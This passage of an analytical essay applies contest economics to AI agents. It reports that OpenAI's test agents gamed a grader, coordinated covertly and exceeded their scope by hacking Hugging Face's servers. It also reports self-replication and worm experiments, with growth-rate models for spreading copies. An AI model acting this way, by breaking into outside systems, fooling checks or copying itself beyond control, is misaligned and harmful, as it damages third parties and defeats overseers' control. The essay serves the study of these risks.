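Averaging over many tasks can also make decisiveness look lower than it is on each task. Suppose that each task needs a certain number of tokens, and that an agent always fails with fewer and always succeeds with more. Decisiveness on each task is then very high, because a small difference in tokens around the threshold decides the outcome. But if the thresholds vary widely enough across tasks, the average success rate rises slowly as the budget grows, and the formula gives a low m.

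To estimate m, researchers would need to have an attacker and a defender compete on the same system while varying the compute on each side. They would also need to vary the total compute to see whether the ratio or the difference form fits better. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which would make such an experiment possible.

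## Language models that copy themselves onto captured machines

When an AI agent breaks into a machine and starts a copy of itself there, the endowment of the agent's owner grows and the victim's shrinks. In the standard model, the parties fight over butter and their endowments stay fixed, so winning doesn't make a party stronger. A thief can use a captured server to attack another within the hour, whereas money stolen from a smart contract doesn't help him attack anyone else until he spends it on compute.

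### From separate steps to a working chain

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Researchers have since moved from testing the separate steps to the whole process.

UK AISI first tested the separate steps of self-replication. Its test suite, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining money and compute, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a secured system, starting the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 families, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and compute and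 worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI thought models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

These tests are better at ruling out replication than at proving it. A model that fails some of the steps probably can't replicate, but UK AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

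In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could break into a machine and then copy themselves onto it. In an earlier experiment, Pan and colleagues got an older model to copy itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but they gave it access to the target in advance.

Most of the tests ran on a single server, divided into software compartments that acted as separate machines. The agent ran in one compartment. The other held a small web application with one easy flaw, which the researchers had planted, and no defences. They built four such applications and ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they gave the agent a single prompt to break in and install a copy of itself, with no further help. An attempt succeeded if the target had the model's weights, the software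 to run them and the harness (the program that lets a model operate a computer), and the new copy answered requests.

The table shows results against the first target. The success rate excludes runs where the model refused the task, and the last column counts those runs as failures.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate | Counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
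| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
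| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

Anyone can download the open-weight Qwen models and retrain them to stop refusing, so their rate without refusals is the better guide to what a determined attacker would achieve. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's to copy.

Installing a copy was harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but left a working copy in only 19 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 left a working copy in 16 per cent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 81 per cent. All of that improvement came after the break-in, since Opus 4.5 already took control every time and Opus 4.6 did so 97 per cent of the time.

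The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against a second target 9 per cent of the time and against a third 6 per cent of the time. In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It copied itself to the other three in turn, without human help, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one run is little evidence of how often it would work.

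### What a running copy costs

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk, but running the model takes two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Air and colleagues put the rent for both at $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Someone with a thousand stored copies of the smaller model would have to pay at least $24,000 a day to run them all.

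An attacker who captures the machines pays none of this. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) concludes that each new infection by a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another, costs the attacker nothing extra. That is true of the attacker's spending, but using a captured chip to capture more machines still has an opportunity cost, because the attacker could instead rent it out or mine cryptocurrency with it.

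Palisade's figures suggest that capturing more machines would yield a far higher return than GPT-5's scan of smart contracts, which would have returned $1.06 for every dollar. Qwen3.6-27B needs about three attempts per success, so if each attempt takes an hour, each success uses three hours of an A100's time. If the victim takes ten days on average to remove the copy, the attacker gets 240 hours on a similar chip, or 80 hours for every hour used.

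This calculation leaves out the cost of finding a suitable machine, because the researchers told the agent where the target was. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding machines with the right chips that current models can break into.

Guan and colleagues' worm needs fewer chips per fighter. It installs the language model on captured machines that have a suitable graphics chip. On weaker machines, such as household devices, it installs only the harness, which sends prompts to a captured machine that can run the model. The weaker machines give the worm more places to attack from.

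### When copies multiply

A simple rule shows whether the copies would spread. Let a be the number of attempts each copy makes per day, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the share of copies that defenders remove each day. The number of copies grows if

a × s > d

In this example, each copy tries to copy itself onto another machine once a day and succeeds 19 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of copies are removed each day, 100 copies become 109 after a day, and their number doubles in about eight days. Each copy lasts ten days on average and makes 1.9 others. If 25 per cent are removed each day, the average copy lasts four days and makes 0.76 others, so 100 copies become 94 after a day and eventually die out.

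| Attempts per day | Success rate | Removed per day | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% | Doubles in 3 days |
| 1 | 19% | 10% | Doubles in 8 days |
| 10 | 1.9% | 10% | Doubles in 8 days |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | Doubles in 9 days |
| 1 | 19% | 25% | Halves in 11 days |
| 1 | 6% | 10% | Halves in 17 days |

Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell to 9 and then 6 per cent on later targets. If those rates are typical, its copies would die out at 10 per cent removal. The 19 per cent rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 9 successes in 47 runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 33 per cent. At 10 per cent removal, the number of copies would hardly grow at the low end of that range and would double every three or four days at the high end.

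Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate shouldn't be used in the rule, because Opus makes copies of Qwen, which succeed only as often as Qwen does. Suppose one Opus agent makes one attempt a day, adding 0.81 Qwen copies on average. If each copy also makes one attempt a day and succeeds 6 per cent of the time, and defenders remove 10 per cent of them a day, the number of copies levels off at about 20 (0.81 / (0.10 − 0.06)). At these rates, a strong model that can't copy itself can keep a small group of weaker ones going, but the group won't grow without limit.

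An outbreak can fail by chance while there are few copies. At 19 per cent success and 10 per cent removal, a single copy's line still dies out about half the time, because defenders may remove it before it has made another. If the attacker starts with ten copies, all ten lines die out less than once in 500 tries. An attacker that can run several copies on its own hardware is therefore much more likely to start an outbreak than a lone copy is.

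Growth also slows as the copies run out of machines to capture. Suppose that 1,000 machines are vulnerable and each copy picks its targets among them at random, so that more and more attempts hit machines that are already running a copy. The number of copies stops growing when

a × s × (1 − I/N) = d

where N is the number of vulnerable machines and I the number running a copy. In the example, this happens at 474 copies. It assumes that owners remove the copy but leave the flaw, so the machine can be captured again. If they also repair the flaw, the standard formulas for epidemics give a peak of about 136 copies, after which the outbreak dies away. By then about 770 of the 1,000 machines have run a copy at some time.

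Guan and colleagues tested their worm on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. In 15 runs of seven days each, it spread from one machine to an average of 20.4, and the longest chain of copies was seven generations. On average, the number of infected machines doubled about every day and a half. Removing 10 per cent of them a day would make little difference to growth that fast, but the size of the network limits it, since at the same pace the worm would have infected all 33 machines in about eight days.

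New flaws can raise the limit on how far a worm spreads. Owners could stop older worms by repairing the few flaws those worms exploited. Guan and colleagues' worm read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its language model was trained. So an owner who repairs every known flaw may be vulnerable again a week later, when new ones are published.

### When the prize is more hardware

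Capturing machines can be a much faster way to grow than buying them. If a machine earns its purchase price in a year of legitimate work, an owner who spends all the earnings on more machines adds about 0.3 per cent to the stock each day. In the example with 19 per cent success and 10 per cent removal, an attacker adds 9 per cent a day. At these rates, an attacker who wants as much compute as possible would use every machine for attack first and switch to production only when vulnerable machines run low.

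The standard model can include hardware in the prize. Suppose that two equal parties fight once, that all the machines survive and go to the winner along with the butter, and that each unit of endowment is worth K units of butter afterwards. The same steps as before (this version comes from no source) give the share of resources that goes into guns:

G/R = m(1 + K) / (1 + m)

At m = 1, the share is 50 per cent if captured hardware is worthless, 75 per cent if K is 0.5, and 100 per cent, its maximum, if K is 1 or more. A machine that will work for years is worth far more than its output in a week, so K could be high enough to end production. But K is small if the owner will take the machine back within days, so removing copies quickly reduces both their number and the incentive to fight.

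*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* models contests in which winners carry their gains into the next contest. In every round, each of 10,000 simulated players on a grid interacts with its four neighbours. Cooperators create wealth together, defectors exploit them, and fighters create nothing. Whenever a fighter meets a neighbour, both stake part of their wealth, and the winner takes the loser's stake. The ratio form sets the odds, so past winnings improve a player's chances. At the end of each round, every player loses a fixed fraction of its wealth, a loss called depletion.

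The results depend on how fast wealth disappears. In the main simulations, which have a decisiveness of 0.45 and a depletion rate of 10 per cent, fighters and cooperators can coexist as long as players stake at least about 40 per cent of their wealth. Without depletion, fighters take over whenever players stake more than about a quarter of their wealth. Nobody is then left to create wealth, and the fighters pass a fixed stock back and forth. If all wealth disappears every round, fighters have nothing to stake and can't survive. Removing copies from captured machines has a similar effect to depletion, but it takes only from attackers, while depletion takes from everyone.

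Carrying winnings forward widens inequality when fighting is decisive. Suppose one player stakes 60, another stakes 40, and the winner takes all 100. At m = 2 the richer player expects to end up with 69, so the gap grows on average. At m = 0.5 the richer player expects 55, so the gap shrinks. At m = 1 each player expects to keep what it started with, although one of them loses everything in any single contest. In the simulations, high decisiveness hurt the fighters because cooperators were usually richer and so won most contests. By the same logic, decisive fighting would protect large, well-defended owners of compute from small attackers, but it would also help an attacker that had already captured a lot of compute.

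A large enough lead may end the fighting. *Accumulation of individual fitness or wealth as a population game* (2017) models two individuals who meet, see each other's wealth, and choose whether to fight or give way. The chance of winning follows a version of the difference form, and the loser of a fight suffers a penalty. If one is much richer, the poorer gives way to avoid that penalty, and the richer takes everything. This outcome is the opposite of Hirshleifer's paradox of power.

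*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyzes contests made up of a series of battles. If every battle has a lasting effect on the outcome, a few lucky early wins can give one side a persistent advantage even when the two sides start out equal. This discourages the rival, and both sides put in less effort. If the effects of early wins fade, total effort can approach the full value of the prize. Removing copies from captured machines makes the advantage from early captures fade, so it might keep both sides putting heavy effort into the contest for longer, as well as slowing the spread of copies.

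### Easy targets and absent defenders

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist who was not involved in Palisade's study, compared its test environments to "soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he accepts that the experiment was probably the first of its kind but expects much weaker results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and the passwords the agent needed were in places where real applications rarely keep them.

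Harder targets lower s, the success rate in the growth rule. If the rate fell from 19 to 1.9 per cent on real machines, a copy making one attempt a day would have to survive for more than 53 days on average for the number of copies to grow. Ten attempts a day would make up for the lower rate, but on a monitored network each failed attempt might alert somebody.

Nobody was removing copies in Palisade's tests, which matters as much as how easy the targets were. Air and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant's estimate that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intruder. If organisations removed copies as soon as they detected them, and the risk of detection was the same every day, about 7 per cent of copies would be removed each day. At a 19 per cent success rate, the number of copies would then double in six days.

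That estimate probably understates how quickly this kind of intruder would be removed. O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after each break-in would be very conspicuous. Moving 119 gigabytes in an hour requires a sustained rate of about 260 megabits per second. Owners who pay several dollars an hour for a chip may also notice when somebody else is using it. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that copies appear faster than people can respond. Some of the agents also downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending them between the two machines.

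The shortage of suitable machines is the strongest objection at present. Air and colleagues agree that few servers on the internet have chips that can run these models, so N is small. They expect N to grow as capable models get smaller and more servers have such chips.

Anthropic has tested whether models could run without any data-centre chips. Its researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model from Google across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model ran, but slowly. For $825, the price of the 15 boxes, a buyer could instead rent an A100 for between two and a half and five weeks. An attacker who captures the boxes pays for neither the boxes nor the rental, and there are far more television boxes than data-centre chips.

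A copy spread over 15 boxes is also fragile. If each box has a 10 per cent chance per day that its owner will disconnect or reset it, all 15 survive the day only about one time in five. Without spare boxes, the copy would last as long as one on a single server with the same 10 per cent risk only if the daily risk to each box were no more than about 0.7 per cent.

In a second experiment, Anthropic's researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the sequence. Anthropic estimates that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a copy rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much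 as 84 per cent in later ones, so a worm might get better at copying itself as it spreads.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objects that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Nolan quotes his conclusion that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer's point about passwords is a good reason to distrust the success rate, but the instructions matter less because a criminal would give them too.

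Neither experiment measured removal, which could be very slow on household devices because hardly anyone monitors a television box. In a made-up example, if each captured box led to the capture of another once every 100 days, and owners replaced their boxes every two years on average, the number of captured boxes would double in about 80 days.

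## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers had told the agents in the replication experiments to break into other machines, but these agents had no such instruction. About 700 agents took part, all running on compute that OpenAI had set aside for a test.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports from August 2026. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6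 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to get through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off so that it could measure their full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

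The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they all drew on the same internal store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent used the store to leave a note asking for help. The agent's task was impossible because the flaw it had to exploit gave no way of reaching the flag. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

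Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. An agent could have submitted that flag and passed. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

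The search led some of them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working login details that somebody had left exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's production servers and began to spread. OpenAI says they ran commands on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July most of the attacking agents suddenly stopped, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

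### What they were looking for

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

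OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the solutions. Fortune (2026) had reported the same in July, when Hugging Face published its own reconstruction. Looking for solutions is hard to separate from looking for clues about the grading, because a record of somebody else's attempt might contain both, and in either case the agents were trying to pass. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face did not, so their reading is probably the better one for most of the agents.

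Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and carried on with the attack.

### From test to attack in one morning

At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. About a fifth of the agents on the board were then taking part in the attack. That share rose rapidly to more than 90 per cent, with more agents joining between 08:00 and 09:00 than in any other hour. By about 16:00 an agent was running its own commands on the company's servers. By comparison, Detroit had needed six months to change over, after a year and a half of preparation.

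Nobody bought a chip or launched an agent for the attack. The agents stopped one piece of work and started another, and this ability to switch makes compute convertible. This conversion was unusually easy because the agents were already set up to hack, with their safeguards off. The case is therefore weaker evidence about how quickly an agent that processes invoices could be switched to attacking.

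The agents switched much faster than their owner, OpenAI, reacted. On 27 June, before the attack, an OpenAI monitoring tool detected suspicious activity from an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI noticed further suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

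Hugging Face had trouble converting its own compute to defence. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that the security team first noticed a large number of simultaneous attack attempts, some clumsy. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, the team then tried to analyse the attack with closed AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it had to switch to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. A defender with plenty of hardware may therefore still lose time if its model's safety restrictions block work on attack code.

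### How much compute went into it

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute the attack used. It also removed the agents' budgets from Wijk and colleagues' report to protect its intellectual property.

According to the published times, the main phase lasted about 21 hours, from the discovery on the morning of 11 July until most of the attackers stopped. If all 700 agents had worked on it throughout, they would have spent about 14,700 agent-hours, which is a rough upper limit. The true number must be lower, because many joined later and some may have soon moved on. Agent-hours also do not convert neatly into chips, because one chip can serve several agents and an agent waiting for a command to finish uses very little compute.

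The attack was probably a small share of OpenAI's test. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, so 700 agents are at most 3.5 per cent. Their share of the compute could have been higher, because OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

The investigation may have cost more than the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits to analyse the records, or about $570 per attacking agent. In AISI's hacking tests, by comparison, an attempt with 50 million tokens never cost more than $60.

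### Spending somebody else's compute

In the standard model, a party that buys a gun gives up some of its own butter. These agents owned nothing to give up. OpenAI paid for the machines and Hugging Face suffered the break-in, but neither the expense nor the harm affected an agent's score. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists this externality, harm to others that the test does not count, among the conditions that make unintended hacking more likely.

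An agent stood to lose only its chance of passing by honest work, and on an impossible task that chance was zero. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. As with the Colombian coffee pickers, those with the least to lose from leaving their work were the most likely to leave it. But part of the gap arises simply because an agent stops once it solves its task, so it has less time to come across a message board.

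The standard formula shows what happens when whoever directs the fighters doesn't pay for them (this calculation doesn't come from a source). The earlier contest had a prize of 400, m = 1 and fighters that cost 10 each. If the decision-maker on side 1 pays only a tenth of that cost and somebody else pays the rest, side 1 fields 33 fighters against 3 and wins 91 per cent of the time, just as it did when its fighters really were ten times cheaper. The two sides together spent about 66 when side 1's fighters were cheaper, but here the total is about 364, and roughly 300 of that falls on somebody who had no say in the decision. If the decision-maker pays nothing, it has no reason to stop adding fighters before its budget runs out.

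An owner can limit this by monitoring its agents, and the law can give it a reason to do so. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued two OpenAI entities over the attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. The state wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants, so the injunction would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count violations differently.

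The prize also differed from butter, such as a harvest, which one party can gain only at another's expense. An agent that passed its test took nothing from the other agents, and a trick that worked on the grader would have worked for all of them. Hugging Face wasn't competing with the agents to divide output either. It did not know about the contest until they were inside its systems, and it still had its files after they copied them.

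Neither report shows an agent comparing what its compute could produce with what it could take. Some agents did weigh risks to their own task. One had invented a way to send information about the grader back to the board after its run ended. Shortly before finishing, it considered a more ambitious version. It put the risk of spoiling its own result at more than 10 per cent, then at perhaps more than 20, for very little in return, and deleted the whole thing. Its calculation was about passing a test and did not include the cost of the machine.

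### One claimant or 700?

During the attack, the agents behaved much like a single claimant. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. Apart from a few explicit trades, they shared stolen login details and working methods without asking for anything in return. They divided the attack into "lanes", and a handful of agents coordinated the others. In the wider effort to fool the grader, one agent sent hundreds of assignments. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to that agent.

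Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the group. To find out how the grader or the test machines worked, an agent had to try experiments that could crash its own run. Recruiters looked for volunteers, and one pressed a reluctant agent by arguing that the agent's own result was already worthless and that the information would save hundreds.

This resembles the loyalty that Shulman expected among copies, but most of the agents that sacrificed themselves had little to lose. The recruiters usually chose agents that had nearly used up their budgets. Others had already seen the calculated flag and believed that the grader would fail them for it. Giving up a good chance of passing would be stronger evidence of loyalty, but none of the clearest cases in the report involved that. One volunteer still had a very large budget, but it too reasoned that it probably had almost no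 chance of passing.

Wijk and colleagues also did not notice any free-riding, although Hausken's theory predicts it in groups whose members have separate interests. A member of such a group shirks because he has to give up something of his own to fight. An agent on OpenAI's budget gave up nothing of its own, and if its task was impossible, it had no better use for the time. Another possible reason is that OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to channels it had not approved.

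The agents also showed signs of having separate interests. They tended to prefer work that helped with their own tasks. They sometimes ignored each other's requests to wait, and one complained that somebody had overwritten shared files. After cases of mistaken identity, 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them.

At most about 50 of the 533 stayed out of the attack, and they did not form an opposing side. The report describes only one clear refusal, by an agent that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent kept using stolen access but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, but none that gave a warning. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined the attack, but they can't all be counted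 as refusing because some may have stopped running before it began.

This evidence suggests that the agents were one claimant in the attack, because they had nothing to fight each other over. It shows little about how they would have behaved if OpenAI had allowed only ten of them to pass. Each shared discovery would then have helped a competitor, and the 700 agents might have become separate claimants even though they were copies of much the same model.

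### Why the rate depends on who is counted

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 test runs. This result can't be usefully compared with the share of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack, because that share is almost entirely unknown.

| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that joined the attack | 533 already active on the board | Over 90% |
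| Agents that joined the attack | About 1,200 that used the board | About 58% |
| Agents that joined the attack | At least 20,000 launched | At most 3.5% |
| AISI runs with an unsanctioned action | 122 | 8% |

OpenAI's agents look either eleven times as likely to misbehave as AISI's or less than half as likely, depending on the row. The first two rows include only agents that found the board, most of which were already looking for a way to cheat.

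The agents' decisions were also not independent. One agent's discovery on the morning of 11 July brought in hundreds of others within hours, so the 700 are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. If AISI's runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of 10 in 122 would be about 4 to 15 per cent. A similar interval would not be meaningful for the attack, because another test of the same size might produce no message board and no attack.

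The two counts also measure different things. An unsanctioned action is a single step, while joining the attack could involve many. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK, or about 25 for each agent that took part.

Finally, such a rate depends on the model's setup as well as the model itself. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get, instead of the lighter setup that OpenAI uses for research tests. A change in setup could therefore easily affect the rate by more than the difference between 8 and 3.5 per cent.
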